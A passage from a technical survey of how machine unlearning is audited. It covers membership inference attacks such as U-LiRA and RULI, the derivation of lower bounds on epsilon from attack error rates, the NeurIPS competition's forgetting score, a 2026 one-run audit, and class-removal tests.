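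Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the population attack did about equally well. After unlearning with SCRUB or the sparsity-based method, U-LiRA was more than 70% accurate and the population attack less than 60%, so U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The population attack did worse even though it was trained on outputs from the model it was attacking.

The averages again hide large differences between images. Most methods made most forgotten images harder to identify, but every method made some easier to identify than before unlearning. For users whose images became easier to identify, asking to be forgotten would have increased the risk.

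Chance also affects the attack's result. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one image in 100 models that differed only in the order in which they processed the data. The average membership probability was above 0.9, but in 20 of the models it was below 0.6, and in 10 of them the attack wrongly concluded that the model had never trained on the image. A low probability in one deployed model is therefore weak evidence that the method protects the user whose data was unlearned, because a different data order might have exposed them.

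### Unlearning too little, then too much

Hayes and colleagues also tested a language model, Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 they wrote for the test: 100 random strings, 100 containing invented personal information such as a salary, and 100 with false answers. The model memorised all 300. They then tried to unlearn one group at a time, using either gradient ascent on the examples to be forgotten or further training on the others. Because fine-tuning on so little data is fast, they could train ten shadow models on each side.

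U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% except on the random strings, while the population attack again made the protection look much better. On the personal information, U-LiRA's accuracy declined slowly and was still near 80% after ten passes of unlearning.

The random strings behaved differently. At first, the attack worked because the models assigned these strings higher probabilities than never-trained models did. After two passes of unlearning, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily and the attack's success dropped sharply. With more passes, the unlearned models came to assign the strings lower probabilities than never-trained models did, and by the tenth pass the attack was as successful as before unlearning.

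Examples cross over at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all. Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this with an unlearning method designed around U-LiRA. For each string, the method first calculated the average probability under models that had never trained on it, then stopped unlearning the string once the model's probability fell below that average. These strings often kept getting less probable anyway, because unlearning the remaining ones affected them too. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

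### When the scores don't follow a bell curve

Fitting a Gaussian requires estimating only a mean and a standard deviation, so it works with relatively few shadow models. But it can miss an obvious difference between unlearned models and models that never saw the example. Suppose half of the unlearned models have a high score on the example and half have a low one, while the models that never saw it have scores mostly in between. If the unlearned and never-trained-on-it scores have the same mean and variance, the fitted curves are identical and U-LiRA does no better than chance.

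Hayes and colleagues built an artificial case much like this. U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58% with Gaussians and nearly 80% with kernel density estimates, which follow the observed scores without assuming a shape. In a milder case among their CIFAR-10 images, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. An auditor should plot the shadow scores for at least some examples before relying on the fitted curves.

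With few shadow models, it is hard to estimate the standard deviation of each example's scores. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a version of U-LiRA with three shadow models on each side. If an auditor fits a separate Gaussian to three scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With 128 scores, it is probably within about 15% of the estimate. When shadow models are scarce, a single standard deviation shared by all examples is more stable, but it gives up some of the advantage of a tailored attack.

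The full version of U-LiRA is still in use. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls it the strongest per-example attack for unlearning to date and reports using 1,280 models to run it on CIFAR-10.

### Privacy leakage and efficacy

U-LiRA gives one number for what may be two different problems. Suppose an unlearning method slightly damages the model, lowering its score on every photograph outside the retain set by 1. Retrained models average 1.5 on a withdrawn user's photograph, and unlearned models average 0.5, whether or not they trained on it. The unlearned model is then clearly different from a retrained one, but querying it doesn't reveal whether the user's photograph was in the training data.

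*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* presents an attack called RULI that measures the two separately. It uses three groups of shadow models for each example:

- Q₁ trained on the example and unlearned it along with others.
- Q₂ never trained on the example but unlearned other examples.
- Q₃ never trained on the example and unlearned nothing.

Privacy leakage is the attack's success at telling Q₁ from Q₂, and efficacy depends on its success at telling Q₁ from Q₃. For the slightly damaged model, Q₁ and Q₂ have the same scores, while Q₃ has higher ones.

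Naderloui and colleagues criticise U-LiRA for using Q₃ to measure privacy. The criticism applies to the published algorithm and to the PaLM 2 experiment. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, Hayes and colleagues seem to have drawn all their shadow models from the pool that had already gone through unlearning. If so, they compared Q₁ with Q₂, and their figure of more than 70% measures privacy leakage.

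RULI also uses kernel density estimates instead of Gaussians, and it targets the examples most likely to leak. Naderloui and colleagues first ran LiRA on ordinary CIFAR-10 models to find 600 images that were easy to identify as members, which they call vulnerable, and 600 that were hard to identify. They then compared the privacy attack on random images with the attack on vulnerable images when the forget set mixed both kinds:

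| Method | AUC, random (%) | Caught at 1% false positives, random (%) | AUC, vulnerable (%) | Caught at 1% false positives, vulnerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-based | 45 | 1 | 56.9 | 1.9 |
| SCRUB | 52 | 3 | 73.5 | 8.5 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 56 | 7 | 76.2 | 22.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 52 | 4 | 77.5 | 18.5 |

SCRUB and NegGrad+ look almost safe on random images, but on vulnerable ones the attack detects about a fifth of the images NegGrad+ was supposed to forget. Each figure comes from a single run with roughly 200 unseen images, so a 1% false positive rate means about two images, and small differences between methods may be due to chance.

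The results also add to the evidence against using the accuracy gap to judge unlearning. On the mixed forget set, SCRUB had a gap of 7.5 points and the gradient ascent method had a gap of 7.75, but the attack identified more than twice as many of the vulnerable images after gradient ascent as after SCRUB.

Forgetting only vulnerable images was often safer than forgetting them together with easy ones. For SCRUB, the AUC was 57% with vulnerable images alone. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed batch leaves too small a change for the vulnerable images. Real deletion requests will usually include both kinds, so testing a method on vulnerable images alone can underestimate the risk.

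To find out how much of the difference came from the new attack and how much from the choice of images, they ran their own implementation of U-LiRA on both kinds of target. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Method and target images | U-LiRA, privacy accuracy (%) | RULI, privacy accuracy (%) | RULI, efficacy attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, one class | 53.8 | 53.3 | 65.1 |
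| SCRUB, vulnerable | 62.8 | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| Sparsity-based, one class | 50.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| Sparsity-based, vulnerable | 55.7 | 54.4 | 81.1 |

Most of the increase in measured leakage comes from choosing vulnerable images, which also raises the leakage that U-LiRA measures. The sparsity-based method shows most clearly why leakage and unlearning efficacy should be measured separately. It leaks little about which images it forgot, but the efficacy attack distinguishes its scores from a retrained model's 81% of the time.

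In Naderloui and colleagues' tests, U-LiRA is right 53.8% of the time against SCRUB, while Hayes and colleagues reported more than 70% with the same network, dataset and kind of forget set. The implementations differ, and Naderloui and colleagues had about 30 shadow models for each role instead of 128, but differences between the models themselves probably matter more. Hayes and colleagues trained on half the data without augmentation (showing the network shifted or flipped copies of each image), and their models got only 73% of test images right. The shadow models in the later paper were at least 88% accurate. A model that generalises poorly tends to respond very differently to its training images than to new ones, which makes an attack easier. The 70% figure therefore shows what SCRUB can leave behind in a badly overfitted model, and it may not apply to a particular provider's model.

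RULI takes less computation than U-LiRA because each shadow model keeps a third of the target images, unlearns a third and never sees a third, so 90 models give every image 30 scores in each role. For 1,200 target images, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA.

### A cheaper score from four reference models

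Mirlach and colleagues, who judged a method by how closely it approaches retraining, use a much smaller correction for difficulty. Their score adapts the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), and needs only four reference models trained on the retain set:

score(x) = ln( p(x) / p̄(x) )

where p(x) is the audited model's probability for the correct class and p̄(x) is the average probability from the four reference models. If the audited model gives a hard photograph a probability of 94% and the reference models average 82%, the score is 0.14. If an easy photograph gets 99.8% and the reference models average 99.3%, the score is only 0.005. A high score means that the model is more confident than the photograph's difficulty would explain.

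Mirlach and colleagues report this attack next to an ordinary one based on the loss. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a random 10% forgotten, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | AUC, loss attack (%) | AUC, four reference models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Retrained | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| SalUn | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| AMUN (trains on adversarially altered images) | 49.8 | 52.6 |

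The reference models expose slightly more leakage from each approximate method. AMUN scores almost the same as retraining under the loss attack, but 2.4 points higher under the reference-based attack. The correction doesn't always help. It makes no difference on the original model here, and for a transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder benchmark with 200 classes, the loss attack was better at identifying the original model's training images, with an AUC of 94.7% against 87.8%.

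The score has two limitations that U-LiRA avoids. It uses the reference models' average but not how much they vary, so a ten-point difference counts the same whether or not retrained models usually agree on a photograph. It also relies on the model being unusually confident on forgotten examples. When Mirlach and colleagues used AMUN to forget 1% of the images, the AUC was 44.2%, below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests over-unlearning.

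The test is still attractive as a first check because it takes little computation. An auditor who has already retrained several models for comparison can use four of them as the reference models with almost no extra computation, and train a fifth to check that its score is near 50%.

### Leakage about people whose data stays

Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for their data to be removed. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on retained images before and after unlearning and found that NegGrad+ made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of them, and SCRUB and the sparsity-based method on more than half. Many methods include extra training on the retain set, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise those images.

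Some attackers may want to sort examples into three groups: retained, forgotten and unseen. Before unlearning with SCRUB, retained and forgotten images have the same scores, because the model trained on both. Afterwards, the forgotten images look more like unseen ones, which makes the retained images easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues gave U-LiRA a third curve for retained images and found that it was no less accurate, because it mostly confused forgotten and unseen images with each other.

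Exact retraining doesn't remove this risk. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* reports that a population attack recognised about 80% of retained CIFAR-10 images as members before the model was retrained without the forget set, and more than 90% afterwards. These figures cover only retained images, so some of the rise could be because the attack became more likely to label any image a member. The paper's own attack combines the model's probability for the correct class before and after unlearning. In most tests, it identified retained, forgotten and unseen images better than earlier attacks did.

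Access to both models is plausible, because users who request deletion may well query the model before and after to check whether anything has changed. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, use this access to find out whose data is still in the model. They compute

Δ = p(after) − p(before)

for the correct class. Retained images barely change, because both models have memorised them, while the model's confidence in unseen images moves around more. Their attack fits one Gaussian to a rescaled Δ for members and another for non-members, and applies the same pair to every image, so it needs only a few shadow models.

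When a ResNet-18 was retrained on CIFAR-10 without 5% of the data, the attack was right 93.9% of the time. It was right 84% of the time using confidence from only the original model, and 86% using only the retrained one. But the retrained model's accuracy on validation images was 67%, compared with 81% for the original. Removing 5% of the training data shouldn't cause such a large drop, and a worse model will naturally change its answers on unseen images. On the house numbers in SVHN, validation accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the attack was right 82% of the time, compared with 70% using either model alone. The extra risk from seeing both models seems real, but the CIFAR-10 result probably overstates it.

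The defences reduce the model's accuracy. Xue and colleagues trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training, and reduced the attack to little better than guessing, but the models lost between 33 and 43 points of accuracy. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage*, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the three-way attack's overall score from 63% to 44%, where guessing gives 33%, and test accuracy fell by about five points.

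Unlearning can also make a model less accurate on vulnerable examples that stay in the data. Naderloui and colleagues kept some vulnerable images in the retain set and checked whether the model still classified them correctly. After sparsity-based unlearning on CIFAR-10, the model got 45% of them right, even though its accuracy on the whole retain set was 95%. The retrained model got 96% of the vulnerable images right. A model can therefore lose most of what it had learned about unusual people whose data is retained, and the usual results table won't show this loss.

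### Whether such a well-informed attacker is realistic

U-LiRA assumes an attacker who has plenty of similar data, can train hundreds of models and knows how the provider trains and unlearns. *WARP* (2025) describes it as an adaptive attack because its shadow models use the same unlearning method and settings as the audited model. Few outsiders could do all this, so critics can reasonably question how much danger an actual user faces when it succeeds.

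Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, make the most detailed case that such attacks appear stronger than they are. They studied LiRA on ordinary models, without unlearning. Training the models with standard measures against overfitting made the attack much weaker and the models more accurate. Starting from a network already trained on other data weakened the attack further.

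They also object to tests in which half the candidates are members. In the RULI experiment with vulnerable images, the attack identified 11.8% of the images SCRUB had forgotten, at a false positive rate of 1%. If half of the candidates are forgotten images, 92% of the images it flags are forgotten ones. That share falls to 57% if one candidate in ten is forgotten, and to 11% if one in a hundred is. An outsider searching a large population for the few people who withdrew their data would mostly flag the wrong people.

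Hayes and colleagues accept that the attack may be unrealistic in most settings, but they argue that privacy is generally a worst-case property, so an evaluation should come as close as possible to the best attack anyone could run. A weaker evaluation may give users a false sense of privacy. Writing about ordinary training, Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes even a few people.

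U-LiRA is a suitable test when the provider claims that the data's influence is gone, even though an outside attacker is unlikely to have the knowledge it requires. Under the (ε, δ) definition, any way of telling unlearned models from retrained ones counts against that claim, including one that no outsider could use. The provider can also give an auditor the training recipe, the unlearning settings and the data, which makes the audit practical apart from the computation. If the provider claims only that users face little risk from the public, the rates of flagged and missed members under realistic conditions are more informative.

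The objection about overfitting also applies to audits, because an auditor who trains shadow models carelessly measures leakage from models unlike the deployed one. The shadow models should follow the provider's own training recipe, including its protection against overfitting, and reach about the same test accuracy as the deployed model.

Jebreel and colleagues also found that the examples LiRA flags at very low false positive rates change a lot between training runs, while the ranking of examples by likelihood ratio is steadier. To find the withdrawn users who are most exposed, a provider should therefore rank them by their average likelihood ratio over several runs, because a list from a single run will miss some of them and include others by chance.

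## Turning attack success into a bound on what remains

A provider's claim that a method is (ε, δ)-unlearning limits how well any attack can do. An attack that is right 77% of the time disproves the claim only if that success rate exceeds the limit. An auditor can therefore work backwards from an attack's success to the smallest ε that is still possible.

### From error rates to ε

Suppose an auditor receives a model and must decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the auditor calls a retrained model unlearned. The false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that the auditor calls an unlearned model retrained.

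Let R be the set of models that the auditor would call unlearned. Retraining produces a model in R with probability FPR, and unlearning does so with probability 1 − FNR. The (ε, δ) definition applies to every set of models, including this one, so

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

It also applies to the models outside R, which retraining produces with probability 1 − FPR and unlearning with probability FNR:

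1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ

Rearranging the two inequalities gives

FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

If ε and δ are both small, no attack can make both error rates low, however much computing power it uses. Solving for ε gives the estimator that Triantafillou and colleagues used in the NeurIPS competition:

ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR), ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) }

If δ is zero, an attack with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40% gives a first term of ln(0.60/0.05) = ln 12, or about 2.5, and a second term of ln(0.95/0.40), or about 0.9. Both inequalities must hold, so ε is at least about 2.5. A provider who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because an attack with a 5% FPR could then catch at most 14% of unlearned models, and this one catches 60%.

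The attack is right 77.5% of the time on average. Because its false alarms are rare, it is much stronger evidence than an attack with the same average but error rates of 22.5% in both directions, which would give an ε of only 1.2.

### What a limited number of models can support

An auditor doesn't know the attack's true error rates, only how many errors it made on a limited number of models. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes one correct detection and no false alarms. The formula then gives an infinite ε, but two more trials could reduce it to zero.

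The usual remedy is to replace each error rate with the upper end of its Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. After x errors in n trials, this is the highest true error rate at which x errors or fewer would still be reasonably likely. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the resulting bound on ε holds with at least 95% confidence. For an attack with observed rates of 5% and 40%, the bound depends heavily on the number of models:

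| Models of each kind | Upper limit on FPR (%) | Upper limit on FNR (%) | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.9 | 63.9 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 11.3 | 50.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 43.1 | 2.2 |

The number of models also caps the bound. With five of each kind, an attack that makes no mistakes could still have a true error rate as high as 52%, so the bound is zero. With 100,000 of each kind and no mistakes, the bound is about 10.2. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary, which makes the bounds conservative. It also recommends one-sided intervals, since only the upper limits matter.

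Tramèr and colleagues used this method to disprove a published guarantee for ordinary training. The claimed ε was 0.21, with a δ of 0.00001, for a network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the standard data and 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. Their attack classified a model as trained on the image if its loss on it was below 2.64. This identified 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and wrongly flagged 174 of those that hadn't, which gives an estimated ε of about 3.3. Using confidence limits that would fail in fewer than one in ten billion audits, they obtained a lower bound of 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. A thousand models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. The error was in the training code, which added too little noise by a factor equal to the batch size.

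They chose the image and the cut-off using separate models, which they then discarded. Many audits skip this precaution and use the same scores to choose the cut-off and compute the bound, trying a range of cut-offs and reporting the highest resulting ε. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) simulated scores from a system with a known privacy parameter. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true value at most 5% of the time, but choosing the best cut-off this way raised the rate to as much as 19.4%, and the problem got worse with more data.

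When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated published audits that had used this shortcut, the best valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. Part of the difference arises because the valid methods are very conservative. Their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than one simulation in 200.

The simplest fix is to choose the cut-off on some of the models and compute the bound on the others. As a default, Dorseuil and colleagues suggest dividing the scores into five parts, choosing a cut-off on each part and computing a bound on the other four. The auditor can report the highest of the five bounds if each one holds with 99% confidence. The auditor must choose the method before seeing the scores, because picking the best of several valid bounds reintroduces the bias.

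### The competition's forgetting score

The 2023 NeurIPS competition applied the estimator to each withdrawn user's photograph separately, because an overall ε can hide large differences between photographs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train N original models on all the training data and N retrained models on the retain set, each with a new random seed.
2. Apply the unlearning method to every original model.
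3. For each photograph in the forget set, record the logit score of all the unlearned and retrained models.
4. Try many rules for telling the two groups of scores apart, and compute an ε from each rule's FPR and FNR.
5. Keep the largest ε, because unlearning should withstand the strongest attack.
6. Convert each photograph's ε into points, average the points, and adjust the result for the model's retain and test accuracy.

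Some rules use one cut-off, while others use two and assign any score between them to the group whose scores cluster more tightly. Triantafillou and colleagues needed rules with two cut-offs because some methods produced scores with about the same centre as the retrained models' but a different spread. If a rule makes no mistakes, the procedure sets ε to infinity. If only one of its error rates is zero, the procedure discards the rule, on the assumption that more models would have revealed some errors. With 1,024 models of each kind, a finite estimate therefore can't exceed about 6.9.

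The forgetting score is

F = (1/|S|) · Σ 2 / 2^n(ε)

where the sum runs over the forget set S, and n(ε) is the number of the bin that contains the photograph's ε. The bins are 0.5 wide and numbered from 1. A photograph with an ε below 0.5 earns one point, one between 0.5 and 1 earns half a point, and each further bin halves the points again.

A method's score under this formula depends mostly on the photographs it unlearns well, and hardly at all on how badly it does on the others. Suppose method A leaves half of the photographs with an ε of 0.3 and half with 3.2, while method B leaves them all with 1.2. Method A scores 0.51 and method B only 0.25, although half of the photographs have a much higher ε under A. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the highest ε instead, but many methods were about equally bad on their worst photographs. Some photographs had an ε near the maximum under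 all 12 methods they analysed. A provider who owes erasure to every user should therefore look at the whole distribution of ε, not only at F.

The procedure picks the strongest rule on the same models it uses to measure ε, so the score isn't a lower bound with a known confidence level either. Triantafillou and colleagues tested the chosen rules on 1,024 new models of each kind to see how much this mattered. Forgetting scores rose slightly, as expected if the rules had partly fitted noise, but the ranking of methods didn't change. The procedure seems reliable for ranking methods but can't refute a specific claim about ε.

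### Cheaper designs

To see how much the score varies, the researchers repeated the whole estimate 20 times. Training new models for every repeat is the most accurate design, but it takes more than 40,000 training runs. They compared it with designs that reuse models:

| Design | Original models | Retrained models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models for every repeat | 20,480 | 20,480 | Standard of comparison |
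| Resampling from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | Good approximation |
| Same models in every repeat, unlearned afresh | 1,024 | 1,024 | Similar scores, same ranking |
| One original model, unlearned many times | 1 | 1,024 | One leading method scores too low |

The competition used the last design, with 512 unlearned models, 512 retrained ones and no repeats, because it had to score submissions from nearly 1,200 teams. Fanchuan, the method that this design underrated, adds no random noise. The unlearned models it produces from a single original model are probably similar, so they can't cover the range of models that retraining produces. The third design avoids this problem with a twentieth of the training, which makes it the best compromise in the table, although it still requires training about 2,000 models from scratch.

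### How the 2026 audit works

The July 2026 audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues tests the whole forget set at once. It adapts a technique from differential privacy, in which an auditor inserts many test examples into the same training run. The auditor first divides the candidate images into m batches, which can be as small as one image. Each run then has four steps:

1. Assign half of the batches at random to the forget set and leave the other half out of the run entirely.
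2. Train a model on the retain set and the forget set together, then unlearn the forget set.
3. Using only the unlearned model's outputs, label r/2 batches "forgotten" and r/2 batches "never used", and abstain on the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses. This count is the overlap score.

Random guessing gives an average overlap of r/2. To guess better, the auditor first uses 50 calibration runs to learn how the model scores each image when it was forgotten and when it was never used, much as U-LiRA does. The auditor then guesses on the batches with the clearest evidence. The bound uses only separate evaluation runs, usually ten.

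The test relies on the fact that the retain set is the same in every run. If the method has a given ε, with δ equal to zero, every unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model. Any two unlearned models with different forget sets are then within 2ε of each other. Let M be the number of ways to choose half of the m batches. Before seeing the model, the auditor considers each assignment equally likely, with probability 1/M. Seeing the model can raise the probability of any one assignment to at most

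e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

The probability of an overlap score of u is at most this limit times the number of assignments that agree with the guesses in exactly u places. The auditor then rules out every ε for which the observed average overlap would have had a probability below 5%.

With six batches, for example, there are 20 possible assignments. The probability that the auditor names the whole assignment correctly in ten runs out of ten is at most (e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19))¹⁰. This is below 5% for any ε under 2.0, so after ten correct runs the auditor would report a lower bound of 2.0 on ε.

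The auditor's settings have a very large effect on the result. These are the bounds for gradient ascent on CIFAR-100:

| Images guessed about | Batches of 1 image | Batches of 10 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.7 | 29.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 2,000 | 90.1 | 51.5 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 4,000 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 13.3 | 1.3 |

Smaller batches allow far more possible assignments, so good guesses are stronger evidence. More guesses also strengthen the evidence at first, but eventually the auditor has to guess about images with little sign either way. The figures in the table differ even though they all describe the same unlearning method on the same data, so bounds from audits with different settings aren't comparable. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' main results for CIFAR-100 use 3,000 guesses, not the 2,000 that gave gradient ascent its highest bound.

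### What the audit found

| Method | CIFAR-100, ε is at least | Shakespeare, ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Interleaved ascent and descent | about 100 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |

Model clipping keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero, adds noise at every step, and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set.

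The test's formula gives a bound of about 80 when the auditor is right on roughly two thirds of the 3,000 guesses, because getting that many right by luck is almost impossible. A bound that high therefore doesn't require the auditor to identify almost every forgotten image. For a single image, false positive and false negative rates of one third each would give an ε of only 0.7.

The highest possible bound also differs between the two columns. On the Shakespeare text, the auditor made 100 guesses about 400 passages, so a perfect score would have given a bound of about 34, compared with more than 1,000 on CIFAR-100. The gap between 79.5 and 0.17 for gradient ascent therefore exaggerates how much better the method did on text. Comparing fine-tuning with gradient ascent on the text is more informative, because the auditor used the same settings for both. The interleaved method also reached 0.17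 when it gave more weight to the forget set and ran the ascent steps for longer.

The Hessian-based update comes from *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Its certificate was designed for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, although Sarmasarkar and colleagues understand it to require a convex loss and attribute the update's high bound to the failure of that assumption. The certificate does require training to keep the length of the weight vector below a limit C, and the calculation to include a regularisation term larger than the greatest curvature of the loss. The audited version used a term of 0.0005, which is almost certainly too small for a deep network.

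The audited version also adds very little noise. In the proof, the maximum error of the update is always larger than C. Even if C were only 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would certify an ε of about 500,000. The audit shows that the method gives no useful guarantee with these settings, without contradicting the theorem.

A second certified method, rewind-to-delete, also had low bounds. It returns to weights saved earlier in training, continues training on the retain set and adds noise. Its proof requires every training step to use the full dataset, and the original CIFAR-100 model trained this way reached only about 4% accuracy. The low bounds are weak evidence for the method because this model had learned little that it could forget.

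### Why a low bound doesn't establish removal

An audit can show that a claim of removal is false, but it can't prove the claim true, because a better attack might find more. Tramèr and colleagues say this of their own test. The guarantee they tested covers every possible image, so it could have been false even if the mislabelled image hadn't exposed the error.

The results for model clipping show how loose an audit can be. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested versions with a certified ε ranging from 1 to 100,000, and the audit's bound was near zero for all of them. A certified ε of 100,000 allows almost any difference between the unlearned and retrained models, so the certificate can't explain the near-zero bound. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the audit misses what is left.

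For certified methods, the auditor divided the forget set into six batches of 750 images, because with smaller batches the guesses were no better than chance. Even if the auditor had guessed the full assignment correctly in all 100 runs, the lower bound on ε would have been only about 3.2, so the audit couldn't have contradicted a certificate with a larger ε.

When an audit finds no trace of the data, simpler problems make it easier to tell whether the audit was weak or the data was really removed. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested two certified methods on convex losses with very few weights, where the auditor can inspect the weights directly. The first method, output perturbation, limits the length of the trained weight vector and adds noise. The second, perturbed Newton, applies a Hessian-based update and then adds noise.

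| Certified ε | Output perturbation, ε is at least | Perturbed Newton, ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10.20 | 2.33 |

With 200,000 samples, this test could show a value of at most 10.20. Both methods set their noise according to the proof's upper bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. For Perturbed Newton, the actual distance was about a fifth of that bound, so the method added four or five times as much noise as it needed. Its low audit results are therefore partly due to better removal than the certificate guarantees. Output perturbation came closer to the maximum distance, so more of the gap between 5 and 1.45 is probably due to the audit.

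For Perturbed Newton on a logistic loss, the bound was zero and the actual distance was only 0.003% of the allowed one, so the zero probably reflects real removal. No comparably simple check exists for model clipping on a deep network, so the cause of its near-zero bound is still unclear. Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained 50 convex models of each kind, fitted Gaussian curves to their weights and drew the 200,000 samples from those curves, so the confidence level for the convex results doesn't account for errors in the fit.

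Testing many examples in the same run also loses information. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that audits based on a single training run can miss severe leaks even if the auditor makes the best possible guesses. They give three examples of algorithms with no privacy guarantee at all:

- An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record. It fully exposes one person, but an auditor who has to guess about thousands of records does barely better than chance.
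- An algorithm usually publishes nothing and occasionally publishes all its data. A single run will probably look safe.
- An algorithm publishes only whether the number of ones among many secret bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits except one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing about any single bit.

Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the last example interference and consider it the main barrier to auditing in one run. The 2026 audit is also open to it, because the auditor doesn't know which other batches influenced the model. Repeating the run doesn't remove interference, because every run has a new random assignment. For certified methods, the auditor judges all six batches jointly, which may help.

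### The restriction to δ = 0

The overlap test is practical only when δ is zero. Certificates based on Gaussian noise need a δ above zero, so a high bound from the test wouldn't strictly refute one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a version for other values of δ, but it multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses. With 4,500 single-image batches and thousands of guesses, that number is greater than e^4400, so even a δ of one in ten billion makes the test useless.

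The restriction seems to come from comparing unlearned models with each other, and a direct comparison with the retrained model would avoid it. Suppose the auditor sets a target of 1,950 correct guesses out of 3,000 in advance. A retrained model contains no information about the random assignment, so the probability that guesses based on it reach the target, which is the FPR, is about e^−140. If guesses based on the unlearned models reach the target in ten runs out of ten, the FNR is at most 26% with 95% confidence. The inequality FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ then gives an ε of at least about 140, whether δ is 0 or 0.00001.

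### The cost compared with retraining

Each run of the 2026 audit took between 45 minutes and an hour on an NVIDIA RTX 4000, a workstation graphics card. Auditing a method without a certificate took 60 runs, including calibration. Every run trains a new model before unlearning, so a provider could have used the same computing time to retrain the model about 60 times. Certified methods needed 1,100 runs: 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible assignments, plus 100 evaluation runs.

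Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning is pointless if checking it takes much more computation than retraining. A provider could audit a method once and then use it for many deletion requests, but only if the method's performance carries over to new data. To test this, the researchers applied the competition methods to a dataset of handwritten characters, adjusting the settings only lightly. Only some still did better than older methods. For Fanchuan, one of the top three entries, none of the settings they tried worked well. A provider who relies on an earlier audit should therefore repeat at least a small version of it whenever the data or the type of deletion request changes.

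## When a whole class is removed: zero accuracy and what stays inside

Suppose a provider has to remove automobiles from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The forget set is all 5,000 automobile training images, and the retrained model is trained on only the other nine classes. It has no automobile label, so its accuracy on automobiles is zero. But the provider can also get zero from any ten-class model by blocking its automobile output, without changing any weights. Zero is the right forget accuracy for a whole class, but it is almost no evidence of removal because it is so easy to reach.

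A retrained model still has to give every automobile some label, and its choice of label is harder to imitate.

### Automobiles become trucks

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that it classified most of them as trucks. The same thing happened with other classes: retrained models assigned the missing images to a few similar classes. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns this pattern into a test called the Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA). It has five steps:

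1. Train a few models without the forgotten class. Most of the experiments use three.
2. For each remaining class, such as trucks, train a simple classifier to tell test images of trucks from test images of the other remaining classes, using only the retrained model's raw score for "truck".
3. Apply this classifier to test images of automobiles and record the share that it takes for trucks.
4. Find the remaining class with the highest average share. This is the forgotten class's nearest neighbour.
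5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for that neighbour with the unlearned model, and compare its share with the retrained models'.

The nearest neighbour of automobiles is trucks, with a share of 90.1%. For handwritten eights in MNIST it is threes (74.6%), and for beavers in CIFAR-100 it is shrews (74.9%).

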